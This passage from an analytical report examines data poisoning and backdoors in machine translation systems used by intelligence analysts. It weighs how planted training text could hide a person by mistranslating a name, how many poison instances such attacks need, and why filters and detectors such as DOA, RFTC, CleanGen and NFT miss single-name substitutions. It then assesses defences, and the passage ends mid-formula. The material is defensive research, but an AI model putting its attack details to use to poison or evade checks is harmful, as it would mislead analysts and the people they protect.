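If the analysts search only the translations, s is zero and the office misses 400 × 0.5, or 200 documents. The actual number would rarely differ from that by more than 20 through chance. If the analysts also search the original text for the name in its own script, and that search is perfect, they miss none. A more realistic search would fail on some unusual spellings and bad scans. If it finds 95 per cent of the documents, and its failures are unrelated to the translation errors, the office misses 10.

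| How the analysts search | Mentions per document | Expected misses out of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| English only | One | 200 |
| English only | Three, each right or wrong independently | 50 |
| English only | Three, all right or all wrong together | 200 |
| English and source, source search finds 95% | One | 10 |
| English and source, source search finds everything | One | 0 |

In practice, the result would fall between the second and third rows. An English search misses a document only if every mention is mistranslated. For three mentions, the probability of that is 0.5³, or one in eight, if the errors are independent. They probably aren't, because sentences in one document resemble each other.

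The example overstates the attacker's gain because it compares the poisoned system with a perfect one. In the test by Lee and colleagues, 41 per cent of outputs had a wrong name without any attack. At that rate, an unpoisoned system would hide the person in 164 of the 400 documents, and the attack would add only 36. Lee and colleagues deliberately used difficult text, so the ordinary error rate for most work should be well below 41 per cent. An office needs to know its own ordinary rate before it can estimate how much damage an attack would do.

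An office that misses 200 documents still has the other 200, so it would know that the person exists but think him half as active as he is. Hiding someone completely is feasible only if few documents mention him. With four documents and the same 50 per cent error rate, the chance of missing all four is about 6 per cent. At an error rate of 90 per cent, close to what Chen and colleagues achieved with a rare surname, it is 66 per cent.

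The figures for the merged file are worse if the wrong name belongs to a real person. If the customs official appears in 100 documents of his own, the broker's 200 documents would make up two thirds of the results of a search for the official.

Searching the source text protects against poisoned training data because the original document is intact. It protects much less against crafted inputs, because look-alike or invisible characters can make the search fail as well as the translation.

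### Why an adversary might not bother

An outsider who plants text doesn't know which system the office uses, what its developer trained it on or when the next training run will start. An existing model can't learn from text published today, and government offices keep their tools for a long time. NLLB-200 dates from 2022, and Motrans from the mid-2000s. Planted text might not affect the office's translations for years, by which time the office may have lost interest in the name.

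The attack also depends on several conditions all being met. A developer has to collect the poisoned text, the text has to pass the filters, enough of it has to remain to outweigh the correct examples, the office has to use a system trained on it, and the name has to appear in what analysts search. If each condition had a 50 per cent chance of being met and they were independent, the attack would work about 3 per cent of the time. A state could try many names and accept the failures, but this helps less than it would if the attempts were independent, because they share some of the conditions. If the office uses a model that wasn't trained on the poisoned text, every attempt fails.

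An attacker can test the effect of planted text when the model is public, because anyone can download an open model or query an online service and see how it translates a name. The attacker then knows whether the planted text worked, but not whether the office uses that model, although contracts, press reports and conference papers sometimes give a hint. Public access helps the defender just as much, because the office can run the same test if it thinks of the right name. Outsiders cannot test an in-house system, which makes it harder to attack with any confidence but also means that only the agency can find a fault.

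Well-known names are harder to attack, as the collision experiments showed, and analysts would notice a wrong name for a head of state anyway. These protections are weakest for obscure names in low-resource languages. Agencies have few linguists in those languages, which is why programmes such as *MATERIAL* exist. So the people an office most needs machine translation to follow are probably among the easiest for an adversary to hide. No experiment has tested this on a real low-resource language with the kind of system agencies use.

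A poisoned public model affects everyone who uses it, which may include the adversary's own diplomats and companies. That harm may be small, because an adversary doesn't need to translate his own language to read it. Any bilingual user can also expose the mistranslation by posting a screenshot, as users did in most of the known incidents. The risk of exposure depends on how well known the targeted name is.

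The most serious objection is that people have easier ways to hide, such as using aliases and code words, meeting in person or keeping the matter off paper. These methods don't depend on a developer's training schedule, but they only cover what the person and his associates write. They can't stop a local newspaper, a court or a company register from printing his real name, whereas a planted mistranslation could in principle affect all of those at once. This advantage is real but narrow, and would appeal to a patient adversary protecting someone who appears in public sources under his own name and whom foreign analysts follow mainly through translation.

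A state or company could avoid most of these problems by training a model and giving it away, because it would control all the training data and would not need to plant web pages. Bolt and Lange-Ionatamishvili (2026) warn in *The NextGen Information Environment* that non-democratic actors may increasingly offer open-source systems to other countries, though their concern is built-in values, surveillance and dependence, not mistranslated names. A developer caught building mistranslations into its model would also lose far more than an anonymous publisher of web pages.

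### What officials and experts say about corrupted data

In a report for the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga, Bolt and Lange-Ionatamishvili call the deliberate poisoning of Western open-source models "a new front in information warfare". They expect it to grow and list it among the catastrophes for which governments should plan. They give no example of a poisoned model and never mention machine translation. The report came out of four informal meetings of experts in 2025, with no prepared papers, and records what well-informed people worry about. According to a notice at the front, it doesn't represent the views of NATO.

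In November 2026, Probasco and Sam Bresnick made the military argument more directly in *The Data Is the Target*, an article for Lawfare (Probasco, 2026). They argue that as armed forces come to depend on AI for decisions, the data behind those systems becomes a target alongside ships and bases. This is hard to avoid, according to the passage reprinted under the same title by Homeland Security News Wire, because such systems work better with more data, which pushes agencies to mix their own secret material with commercial and open sources that anyone can tamper with. Probasco and Bresnick add that an attacker who only wants to fool a targeting system may end up harming civilians or escalating a conflict.

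Their example, the Chinese ship, shows how far a wrong answer can spread, but nothing in the published accounts suggests that anyone had corrupted the data. They begin with targeting and decision systems, but their argument also applies to translation, because the open material that agencies mix in includes foreign-language sources, which a machine translator often processes before any other system does.

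Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, goes furthest in claiming that the danger has arrived. He calls poisoning "no longer a hypothetical vulnerability" and bases this on four cases, none of which shows an attack on an intelligence user. Two are Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users taught to misbehave in 2016, and the Pravda network, whose effect on trained models remains unproven. The other two are research by Carlini and colleagues on web datasets and a study of doses of a blood-thinning drug.

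His account of why intelligence users are exposed is more convincing. Propaganda has to reach and persuade its reader, while poisoned data affects people who never see the original manipulation. He also describes poisoning that lies dormant until a crisis or a particular trigger activates it, which fits a mistranslated name that nobody has yet had reason to look up. The memorandum's summary covers intelligence assessments, targeting and public health but not translation.

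According to an Atlantic Council report, however, military AI brings no fundamentally new kinds of weakness compared with existing cyber risks, although the consequences may be greater. That seems about right for translation, except that an attacker who plants text never has to break into anything.

US government guidance treats poisoned data as a general AI security problem. ExecutiveGov summarises a 2025 information sheet from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which recommends checking where data came from and controlling its quality. It also summarises a White House plan of July 2025 that calls for robust AI in national security. Neither summary mentions translation. ExecutiveGov was promoting a conference, and it overstates the evidence in places, for instance by applying the finding about 250 poisoned documents to models of any size.

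*Introduction to translation technology*, a guide for federal agencies on Digital.gov, tells them to have a competent human translator check every translation. That check would catch a planted name in anything an agency publishes. But an intelligence office can't follow this advice when it scans documents, because it uses machine translation to decide which ones a human translator will see.

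## Screening training data and tracing its origin

A human translator won't see every document, so it would be better to keep planted names out of the system. The developer can search the training data for poison instances, or use only text whose origin it knows.

Screening has worked fairly well against attacks that add words to the training data but poorly against attacks that change words, such as by substituting a wrong name. Records of origin can show who supplied a text and that nobody has altered it since, but they can't show that the text is true.

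### Why quality filters miss a wrong name

Developers discard much of the text they collect. For their system with 29.6 million sentence pairs, Xu and colleagues followed the competition winner's method, removing sentences in the wrong language, sentences longer than 250 words, and pairs in which one side was more than 1.5 times as long as the other. If someone changes the invented town of Varen to Doren in an otherwise good translation, the pair still passes all three tests.

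Filters that score how well the two sides of a sentence pair match, such as the one in Bitextor, tend to miss a poisoned pair because only one word is wrong. A developer could require a higher score, but that would remove good pairs at nearly the same rate as bad ones.

Xu and colleagues call for detectors that respond to small mismatches between the two sentences. They also suggest protecting likely targets by searching for rare or offensive words near the targets' names. Such a search would find "fraud" in front of a person's name, but "Doren" wouldn't be on any list of insults.

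### Testing phrases instead of sentences

In *Foiling Training-Time Attacks on Neural Machine Translation Systems*, Wang, He and colleagues (2022) built a filter called Detect Outlier Alignment (DOA), which examines phrases. It relies on the poisoned English containing something that the German doesn't, and on the planted words making the English less fluent.

The method has five steps:

1. An alignment program works out which German word corresponds to which English word in every sentence pair. It learns this from the corpus itself, including any poison.
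2. From these links, DOA collects phrase pairs. A poisoned corpus might pair the German for "immigrants" with "immigrants" in some sentences and with "illegal immigrants" in others. DOA skips any phrase pair that occurs ten times or fewer.
3. For each remaining phrase pair, it takes a sample of the sentences that contain it and edits the English. It deletes each word of the phrase in turn, then the whole phrase, and then tries the most common other translation of the same German.
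4. GPT-2, an early language model, scores each sentence before and after the edit.
5. If the same edit improves enough of the sampled sentences, DOA discards every sentence pair that contains the phrase pair.

Write T for an English sentence, T′ for the edited version and g for a score that falls as a sentence becomes more fluent. An edit counts as an improvement if

g(T) − g(T′) ≥ ε

The researchers set ε at 1 for deletions and 4 for replacements. They discarded a phrase pair if a deletion improved more than 90 per cent of the sampled sentences, or if a replacement improved more than 80 per cent. For example, if deleting "illegal" improved 19 out of 20 sentences (95 per cent), they would discard the phrase pair.

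They tested DOA on the same kind of talk transcripts that Xu and colleagues used, with German and Czech as source languages. They planted 64 sentence pairs for insertion attacks, about 0.03 per cent of the German–English corpus, and 1,024 English sentences for back-translation attacks. They ran each attack on 100 test sentences and counted a success whenever the toxin appeared in the translation. The table gives the German results, averaged over several phrases per attack.

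| Attack | Poison that DOA found | Success without DOA | Success with DOA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted word | 78.1% | 89.1% | 20.0% |
| Inserted longer phrase | 49.2% | 83.0% | 41.3% |
| Substituted word | 11.5% | 57.9% | 40.5% |
| Planted English sentences, simple insertion of a word | 69.5% | 34.1% | 5.2% |
| Planted English sentences, refined method | 78.0% | 63.8% | 10.7% |

DOA did well against the back-translation attacks, including the refined one, which uses only sentences whose toxin disappears in back-translation. The researchers explain that these attacks need so much planted text that removing part of it defeats them. BLEU hardly changed in any test, because DOA discarded few clean pairs.

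The filter worked much better against some attacks than others, which the averages obscure. For a single inserted word, the 20.0 per cent average has a standard deviation of 37.3 over eight phrases. This would be consistent with six attacks failing and two still working about 80 per cent of the time. With longer insertions, the researchers report that DOA missed the cases about vaccines and immigrants and reduced the success rate of the others to around zero. A developer who ran this filter would therefore have stopped most of the attacks but could not have told which ones remained.

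### Why a changed name is harder to find

When an attacker replaces one town with another, the sentence contains no extra words, so DOA has much less to detect. Wang and colleagues say that substitutions greatly change a sentence's meaning but harm its quality less than insertions. The 11.5 per cent is again an average over eight phrases. A filter that found nearly all the poison for one phrase and none for the other seven would produce the same average. In Czech, DOA found 7.8 per cent of the poison, and the attack's success rate fell only from 47.0 to 37.0 per cent.

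A realistic wrong name would probably be harder to detect than these substitutions, one of which turned "anti-virus" into "inject-virus" and another of which produced a physicist called "Albert Elizabeth". The substitution closest to a plausible change of name turned *The New York Times* into *The San Francisco Times*. The paper doesn't give separate results for each phrase, so it isn't clear whether DOA detected it.

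The method can also miss poisoned pairs when the name is new to the corpus. To test a replacement, DOA needs another translation of the same source phrase, and a name without clean instances may not have one. DOA would then have only its deletion tests, and deleting the town from "The delegation arrived in Doren on Tuesday" makes the sentence worse, so DOA would keep the pair.

The cut-off of ten occurrences matters less. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, an attack on a phrase with no clean instances needed about 16 poison instances to work most of the time, which is above the cut-off. However, a name with several spellings or grammatical endings would split the poison among several phrase pairs, and some of those could fall below the cut-off. The researchers chose the cut-off by intuition, partly to save time. A developer could lower it but would then have to score more sentences, and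 the researchers already describe the scoring as slow.

In the German substitution tests, DOA discarded about 17 clean sentence pairs for every poisoned one it found. This does little damage to a corpus, since the researchers put the total discarded at around 300 pairs. It is more of a problem for an investigator who wants to know whether an attack took place, who would have to read about 18 discarded pairs to find one poisoned pair.

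### What low-resource languages lack

DOA needs accurate word alignments and a good language model for the target language. The language model isn't a problem for an office that translates into English, because DOA uses it only to score the English text. Developers who translate into Javanese or Dhivehi may not have a suitable model.

DOA relies on alignments that can be wrong. An alignment program learns from the parallel corpus, so its alignments tend to be less accurate when the corpus is small. Wang and colleagues expect accuracy to fall further when the two languages differ greatly or when words take many endings. They attribute some of DOA's failures in their tests to wrong alignments, which led it to delete essential parts of a sentence.

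The Czech results suggest that the filter can be much weaker in one language than in another. When the attacker inserted a longer phrase, DOA found 49.2 per cent of the poison in German but only 2.0 per cent in Czech, and the Czech attack still succeeded 76.3 per cent of the time. The same English language model scored the sentences in both tests, so it probably didn't cause the difference. Czech has far more parallel text than most of the languages for which agencies lack linguists.

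An attacker might also tamper with the screening tools. In these tests, the alignment program was trained on poisoned data, and DOA still worked. The researchers consider it "exceedingly unlikely" that someone would poison both the language model and the translation corpus. That judgment seems fair if the attacker is an anonymous web publisher, but less so if it is a state that releases its own models.

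### Grouping suspicious translations

Newer screening methods for language models have almost perfect reported results, but they were tested on much cruder poison. In *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested their two-stage method, RFTC, on two Chinese–English translation datasets.

RFTC first translates each source sentence with a small model that the developer trusts. It then splits the dataset's translation into short sentences and calculates what share of the two-word sequences in each also appear in the trusted model's translation. If the share is below 10 per cent for any short sentence, RFTC marks the sentence pair as suspect. In the second stage, it groups suspect pairs with similar wording. It treats the group with the most varied wording as clean and discards the others, on the assumption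 that poisoned translations resemble each other because they contain the same planted words.

In the main tests, RFTC found between 96.2 and 99.8 per cent of the poison and discarded almost no clean pairs. The attacks worked about 80 to 92 per cent of the time without a defence and never worked with RFTC. ONION, an older method that looks for words whose removal makes a sentence more natural, found all the poison that used the simplest triggers but also flagged at least three quarters of the clean data. GraCeFul, another method from 2025, found between 34 and 100 per cent of the poison, depending on the trigger and dataset.

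In these tests, however, the planted text was always the same irrelevant sentence, added to the end of an otherwise correct translation. Chen and colleagues did not test whether RFTC could detect a single changed word, and it would probably miss one. A twenty-word sentence has 19 two-word runs, and one wrong word in the middle changes two of them. If the trusted model's version shared ten runs with the original translation, it would still share eight, or 42 per cent, with the poisoned one. That is far above the 10 per cent limit, so the pair would never reach the second stage.

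The amount of poison is also unrealistically high. Chen and colleagues poisoned 1, 2 or 5 per cent of the data. One per cent of the 29.6-million-pair corpus would be 296,000 poison instances, but Xu and colleagues needed only 2,048 in that corpus to succeed half the time.

That difference affects the grouping in particular. The first stage flagged about 15 per cent of the clean pairs in a sample of 10,000. If 1 per cent of the data is poisoned, about one flagged pair in 16 is poisoned. If the share is 0.007 per cent, as in the attack with 2,048 instances, about one in 2,000 is. RFTC sorts the flagged pairs into at most ten groups, so it would probably fail to separate so few poisoned pairs from the clean ones.

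RFTC already had one weak result when 1 per cent of the data was poisoned. In the sample of 10,000, it found only 65.4 per cent of the poison that used odd words as triggers. That would leave about 35 of the 100 poison instances, roughly the number that was enough for Xu and colleagues to attack a phrase with no clean instances.

RFTC can also raise false alarms. It discarded 4.74 per cent of one clean translation dataset and 0.04 per cent of the other. A developer can do without those sentences, but can't treat their removal as evidence of an attack.

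The trusted model does not have to be large or entirely clean. Chen and colleagues tried models with between 2 million and 610 million parameters, and only the smallest flagged many more clean pairs than the rest. They also planted an unrelated backdoor in each model, and the first stage worked as well as before. The first stage would presumably fail if the trusted model had learned the same wrong name, which could happen if its developer used the same web corpus.

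The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is similarly cautious. On a web page about an earlier edition of its guide to attacks on AI, NIST says that developers have no foolproof defence against poisoning and other deliberate manipulation.

### Adding verified examples of sensitive names

A developer who can't find the poisoned examples can try to outweigh them with correct ones. Xu and colleagues recommend adding verified clean instances of any name that needs protection, because their collision tests showed that correct examples raise the number of poison instances an attacker needs. Unlike screening, this doesn't depend on the poison looking odd. Adding correct examples also weakened the substitution attack that replaced "help" with "stop".

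In tests on the large system, about twelve clean instances for each poison instance stopped the attack almost completely, while about six did not. At that ratio, a developer who feared 80 poison instances for a name would want about 1,000 clean ones. This is an extrapolation from one common word, and the ratio may differ for a rare name.

Checking 1,000 sentence pairs at ten seconds each takes nearly three hours. Doing this for each of 5,000 names would take one person about seven working years. A developer could save time by putting each name into ready-made sentences, but such uniform examples might protect the name less well in ordinary prose, and these experiments didn't test them.

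The method also requires the office to know the names in advance. An intelligence office may have a list of names but be unwilling to give it to a vendor, because the list would reveal whom the office is watching. The office could instead add the examples itself in fine-tuning. Xu and colleagues advise users to do this for any sensitive phrase and to take special care over terms that appear in the fine-tuning data but only rarely.

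### Giving trusted data more weight

A developer can also give more weight to the trusted part of the corpus. In 2021, Wang and colleagues tried this against their own back-translation attack by repeating the human-translated pairs in training, so that the system relied less on monolingual text. They chose this method because they doubted that a grammar checker, a language model or a program that detects insults could pick out the planted sentences precisely, particularly if the developer didn't know which name was under attack.

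With enough repetition, this partly protected the small system but lowered its score by more than 2 BLEU points. The researchers attribute most of the drop to a mismatch in subject matter, because the trusted pairs came from talks and the test sentences from news. A developer whose trusted text resembled the users' documents would probably see a smaller drop. Even with the drop, the system did much better than one trained on the trusted pairs alone, which scored 18.9.

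In the larger system, eightfold weighting stopped the simple attack, which had hardly worked anyway, but the refined attack still succeeded 43 per cent of the time. The simple formula from the beginning helps to explain why. Let m be the number of poison instances, a the number of clean mentions of the name in the trusted data, b the number in the rest, and w the weight on the trusted data. The poison's share of the mentions is then

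m / (m + wa + b)

The larger system had 109 clean mentions of Einstein in the trusted pairs and 615 in the other text, against 1,024 planted sentences. Raising w from 1 to 8 lowers the poison's share from 59 to 41 per cent. This is close to the measured 43 per cent, but probably by coincidence, since real systems don't follow the formula that closely.

If the trusted data never mentions the name, a is zero in the formula and the weight makes no difference. Weighting therefore helps most with well-known names, which are already better protected than obscure ones. It also assumes that the parallel corpus is trustworthy, but Xu and colleagues showed that an outsider might poison that too.

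### Keeping a record of origin

A developer that can't recognise false text can at least find out where the text came from, and the official guidance is mainly concerned with this. *AI Data Security*, a May 2025 information sheet from the US National Security Agency (NSA), recommends digital signatures, provenance tracking, secure storage and encryption. The NSA produced it with CISA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, according to *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

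The intended readers of CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) include the owners of national security systems and the defence industry, the agencies and suppliers most concerned with this problem. The guidance covers AI data in general rather than translation specifically.

For a translation corpus, a useful record would combine several things:

- A source list gives the website or collection behind each sentence pair and the date of collection. It should also show which pairs came from back-translation, and which system translated them.
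- A dated snapshot is a stored copy of the corpus as it stood on a particular day. It lets a developer work out which models could have learned from a given page.
- A cryptographic hash shows whether anyone has changed a file.
- A digital signature ties that hash to a particular supplier, who creates it with a secret key. Anyone can check it with a matching public key. A hash on its own gives less protection, because someone who breaks into a website and replaces a corpus can replace the published hash too.
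- A record of changes shows who filtered, corrected or added to the data after collection.

The first of ten actions in the guidance, as summarised in Cyber Exchange's *National Cyber Security Centre* (2025), is to use authoritative sources as far as possible and keep a signed database of provenance. How far this is possible in translation depends on the language. Developers could restrict a German system to parliamentary and official texts and still have millions of sentence pairs, but for many small languages they would have almost nothing left.

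### What the record proves

A valid signature proves that a particular supplier signed a file and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the contents are true. The table applies this to several ways a wrong name could enter a corpus.

| What happens | Would a hash or signature reveal it? |
|---|---|
| Someone alters a corpus while a developer is downloading it | Yes |
| Someone buys a lapsed web address and changes the page | Yes, if the dataset's makers recorded a hash of the original |
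| Someone edits Wikipedia just before it publishes a copy | No, because the copy already contains the edit |
| Someone publishes false translations on a website of their own | No, because the file is exactly what its publisher wrote |
| A reverse system drops a planted word in back-translation | No, though the source list would show that a machine made the pair |
| A supplier plants the wrong name | No, though the signature shows who supplied it |

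Signatures can't reveal the attacks that need the least access, such as publishing a web page. They also don't help with honest mistakes, such as the badly matched sentences that Microsoft blamed for its 2008 error, because every source could have had a valid signature.

*Securing AI Data Across The Lifecycle*, a company blog post about the guidance, says that organisations should certify data as free of malicious or inaccurate material before using it. Nobody could honestly do that for a large web corpus, given the error rates that Kreutzer and colleagues found. The post also recommends that data and model suppliers certify that their inputs contain no *known* compromises, but a supplier that had never looked for compromises could truthfully certify this.

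Records of where training data came from are most useful after someone has found a false translation. If each sentence pair is stored with its web address, an investigator can find all the other data from the same site, identify the models trained on it and retrain them without it. A developer that removes duplicates should keep the addresses of all the copies, or the investigator may find only one of several sites.

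A developer could use the same records for screening. If every sentence that translates a certain name as "Doren" comes from one website, and other sites translate the name differently, that translation is worth checking. This method could find a substitution that reads fluently, but none of the screening papers described here tested it. It would produce many false alarms for obscure people, who may appear in only one local newspaper, and would work less well against an attacker who uses a network of many sites.

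### Openly released models with unpublished data

All these methods require access to the training data. An office that downloads a finished model often has only the model file and a general description of how its developer trained it.

An organization that uses a translation model can check the file's hash and signature to confirm that it is the one the developer released. The organization can also look for the date on which the training data ends. If that date is accurate, the model can't have learned from anything published later. The date doesn't rule out text planted earlier, and it doesn't cover data that another company added when it adapted the model.

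The office can't count the clean and poison instances of a name, run DOA or trace a sentence to a website. It could ask the developer to search the data for particular names, but that would reveal its interest in them. It could disguise that interest by asking about a long list of names, but the developer might not be willing to do the search.

Publishing the training corpus wouldn't prove that a model is free of poisoning. Outsiders would have only the developer's word that the model was trained on that corpus, and they could check only by training it again, which is very expensive for a large model. An attacker can also alter the model's parameters directly, which leaves nothing in the training data to find. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current edition of NIST's guide, calls this model poisoning, lists it separately from data poisoning and classifies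 it as a supply chain attack.

A buyer of a commercial product may know even less about the training data, because a vendor that builds on another company's open model, as LILT has done, may know only what that company made public. A contract can require the vendor to describe what it added, but not to supply records it never received.

Xu and colleagues say that users of such models can either trust the vendor completely or add enough clean instances of every sensitive phrase during fine-tuning. An office can do only the second without the vendor's help. It may well work for the names on the office's list, but an analyst often doesn't know that a name is important until it appears in a translated document.

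## Checking the finished model and its translations

An office that has only a finished model can alter it, compare its output with another model's, or test how it translates particular names. Researchers have reported good results for some of these methods, including two tested on translation. But the attacks in those two tests replaced the whole translation with a fixed sentence, so the results are weak evidence that the methods would work against an attack that changes a single name. For names the office already knows, testing each one in a variety of sentences is more dependable.

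### Searching for an unknown trigger

Ideally, an office could check a model for backdoors without knowing what to look for. IARPA's TrojAI programme, which started in 2020, worked on this problem. It concentrated on finished models because many organisations get theirs from vendors or public repositories and can't see the training data (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

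Research teams built detectors to tell which models in a collection contained a backdoor. The language tasks that Reese and colleagues list cover sentiment classification, finding names in text, question answering and, from 2024, large language models, but not translation.

The teams developed two main methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters without running the model. It is fast, but much less effective on large models than on small ones. Trigger inversion works backwards to find an input that sets off the backdoor. It was probably the programme's most successful method, though it needs far more computation.

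Reese and colleagues conclude that today's large language models have too many possible inputs for traditional detection to be feasible. They also say that removing a backdoor completely without harming the model's normal performance is an unsolved problem.

Trigger inversion proved hard in a 2023 competition on language models, even though entrants knew the harmful outputs and had only to find the planted triggers. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) reports that finding inputs that produced those outputs was much easier than recovering the actual triggers.

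An intelligence office wouldn't have that hint, because it wouldn't know which wrong name to expect. In translation, an input that produces "Doren" also proves nothing by itself, since "Doren" may be the right translation. The search would have to find an input for which "Doren" is wrong, and checking that requires a trusted translation.

The TrojAI teams also found that models can develop exploitable faults without an attacker when they learn misleading patterns from ordinary data. So even if a detector worked on translation models, finding a fault would not prove that someone had planted it.

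### Repairing a model with clean data

An office could instead try to repair the model without first checking it for a backdoor. The simplest repair is further training on clean data. This nearly eliminated a backdoor in the 2021 translation experiments, but the dataset was large and included correct examples of the targeted word.

Fine-tuning on a smaller set of clean data gives mixed results. In *CLEANGEN*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned five backdoored chat models on 2,000 clean examples. The attack's success rate fell from 20 per cent to zero in one model but rose from 65 to 76 per cent in another.

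Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues (2024), in *Augmented Neural Fine-Tuning for Efficient Backdoor Purification*, developed a more restricted form of fine-tuning called neural mask fine-tuning (NFT). A network consists of many small units, or neurons, each with its own set of parameters. NFT leaves these parameters as they are and multiplies each neuron's set by a single number, the mask, which can range from 1 down to a lower limit. The repair looks for the set of masks M that makes this quantity as small as possible:

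L(θ ⊙ M)

θ stands for the original parameters, ⊙ for the multiplication, and L for the model's error on clean data. Training can therefore weaken a neuron but can't give it a new function, which limits the damage to the model's other abilities.

For translation, the researchers also deleted random words from the clean source sentences or paraphrased the sentences, and used these altered versions in the repair. They poisoned 10 per cent of an English–German dataset and set aside another 10 per cent as clean data. They copied their attacks from *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks in Natural Language Generation* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2021), which used a version of the dataset with 3.9 million clean pairs. The repair may therefore have used nearly 400,000 clean pairs, more than many low-resource languages have.

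The researchers reported BLEU scores instead of success rates. On poisoned inputs, they compared the output with the attacker's planted sentence, so a high score meant that the attack worked. The repair lowered this score from 99.2 to 3.0, while three other methods lowered it to between 6.1 and 8.5. The repair also slightly lowered BLEU on ordinary text, from 27.0 to 26.6.

The 3.0 is a BLEU score, not a success rate of 3 per cent, and it doesn't rule out that the attack still worked about a quarter of the time. In the version by Sun and colleagues, the planted sentence had four words and an ordinary translation had about 28. BLEU normally pools word counts over the whole test set, so the long translations dominate the score. If about a quarter of the outputs were still the planted sentence and the rest had nothing in common with it, the score would be about 3. The true success rate may well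 be much lower.

The method may also fail to repair the translation of a name for a more basic reason. Karim and colleagues justify NFT by treating the trigger as a disturbance that the model should learn to ignore. Ignoring the trigger is right when it is a nonsense word inserted in a sentence, but a model that ignored a town's name would leave it out of the translation, and the office needs the name translated correctly.

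Their image experiments hint at the same problem. NFT cut the success rate of most attacks on one standard image set to below 7 per cent. The exception, at 21.6 per cent, was an attack triggered by combinations of ordinary image features, with no added mark. A real name is also ordinary content, though the comparison between images and text is loose.

### Comparing two models as they write

CleanGen, the method that Li and colleagues developed, leaves the suspect model unchanged and checks its output with a second, reference model. For each piece of text x that the suspect model proposes, the program calculates a suspicion score

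s = P(x) / P_ref(x)

where P is the probability the suspect model gives to that piece and P_ref the probability the reference model gives it. If the score is 20 or more, CleanGen discards the piece and uses the reference model's choice instead.

Suppose a poisoned translation model gives "Doren" a probability of 0.9 and the reference model gives it 0.01. The score is the ratio of the two, 90, which is above the threshold of 20, so CleanGen replaces the name. If the reference model gives "Doren" 0.06, the score is 15 and the wrong name stays. Because no probability can exceed 1, CleanGen with this threshold never replaces anything the reference model gives a probability above 0.05.

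The researchers tested CleanGen on five attacks against chat models with 7 billion parameters. The attacks succeeded between 20 and 77 per cent of the time without a defence and between 0 and 3 per cent with CleanGen. For the four models whose training they describe, 1, 10 or 25 per cent of the fine-tuning data was poisoned. With CleanGen, generation took 1.3 times as long on average. Scores on MT-bench, which tests chat answers, not translation, hardly changed.

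CleanGen was not tested on translation, but two of the attacks it was tested against resemble an inserted word. It stopped both completely. One added a brand name to otherwise ordinary answers, and the other added a short line to computer code.

Rare names would be harder. A name may appear only a few times in the reference model's training data, and the model may spread its probability over several spellings. The correct spelling could then get less than 5 per cent, and CleanGen might replace it with a worse guess. In the tests, CleanGen replaced fewer than 5 per cent of the pieces in answers to ordinary questions, but in a translation many of the replaced pieces could be parts of names.

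The method also depends on a reference model that the same attacker has not poisoned. It still worked when the reference model had a different backdoor, with attacks succeeding only 0 to 5 per cent of the time. It wouldn't work if both models had learned "Doren" from the same web pages. It also needs the probabilities the models assign to each word, so an office could use it with an open model on its own computers but usually not with an online service.

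### Translating the output back

Another way to check a translation is to ask how likely it is to lead back to the original. Sun and colleagues did this with a reverse system trained on clean data. Write x for a source sentence and y for its translation. They deleted a word from x or paraphrased it to get a slightly different sentence x′, translated that as y′, and calculated

|log p(x | y) − log p(x′ | y′)| / |x|

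where p is the probability the reverse system gives to a source sentence and |x| is the length of the sentence. If the small change removes the trigger, the translation suddenly becomes a good match for its source and the score is high.

They tested four attacks on English-to-German systems. The table gives the results for the larger dataset.

| Trigger | Poisoned inputs caught | Clean inputs wrongly flagged | BLEU on clean text, without and with the defence |
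|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted nonsense word | 98% | 2% | 27.0 and 27.1 |
| Unusual sentence structure | 95% | 3% | 27.0 and 27.0 |
| Combination of ordinary words | 93% | 4% | 27.2 and 26.8 |
| No fixed trigger, only sentences close in meaning to the target | 90% | 14% | 26.9 and 25.1 |

For comparison, ONION, which checks only the source sentence, caught 67 per cent of the inputs with combinations of ordinary words and wrongly flagged 37 per cent of the clean ones. A real name also looks normal in the source, so a check that uses the translation as well has a clear advantage.

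The test conditions favoured the check, however. The training data contained one poisoned example for every two clean ones, and half of the test sentences contained the trigger. In daily use, triggers would be much rarer. Suppose an office translates 10,000 sentences, ten of which set off a backdoor. At the rates for combinations of ordinary words, the check would catch about nine of the ten and wrongly flag about 400 other sentences.

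A single wrong name would also produce a much weaker signal than a wrong sentence. In a made-up example, the reverse system gives each word of a twenty-word sentence a probability of 0.8 when the translation is right and 0.001 when it is wrong. A completely wrong translation lowers the average log-probability by 6.7, but one wrong name lowers it by only 0.33. A paraphrase that keeps the name weakens the signal further, because the error appears in both y and y′ and mostly cancels out. Checking only the name's probability might help, but these experiments didn't test that.

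Wang and colleagues, who built the DOA filter, also object that the defence edits suspicious inputs before translating them, and that removing part of a sentence can leave the translation incomplete or clumsy. An office could avoid this by using the check only to flag suspicious inputs.

An analyst can also do a simple version of the check by translating the English back and comparing the names. This can fail if the vendor trained both directions on the same corpus. A poison instance that trains one system to turn "Varen" into "Doren" also trains the reverse system to turn "Doren" into "Varen", so the name may come back correctly. If Doren is a real and well-known place, clean examples would probably prevent this, and the wrong name would remain after the back-translation.

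### An acceptance test for important names

None of the methods above has worked in a published test on the replacement of one name by another. An office can test for that fault directly, at least for the names it already cares about. A practical test would go like this:

1. List the names with their usual spellings and grammatical forms in the source language, together with every acceptable English spelling.
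2. For each name, collect at least 20 source sentences that differ in subject, structure and the position of the name. Real documents of the kind the office reads are best.
3. Translate them on the office's own computers, with the same version and settings that the analysts will use, so that the vendor never sees the list.
4. Have a program check that each translation contains an acceptable spelling. It should also list any words that keep appearing beside the name, since "fraud" in front of a correctly spelled name would otherwise pass.
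5. Have a linguist look at the failures, and repeat the test whenever the model changes.

If the model mistranslates a name with probability p, and the sentences are independent, the chance that all n sentences miss the fault is

(1 − p)ⁿ

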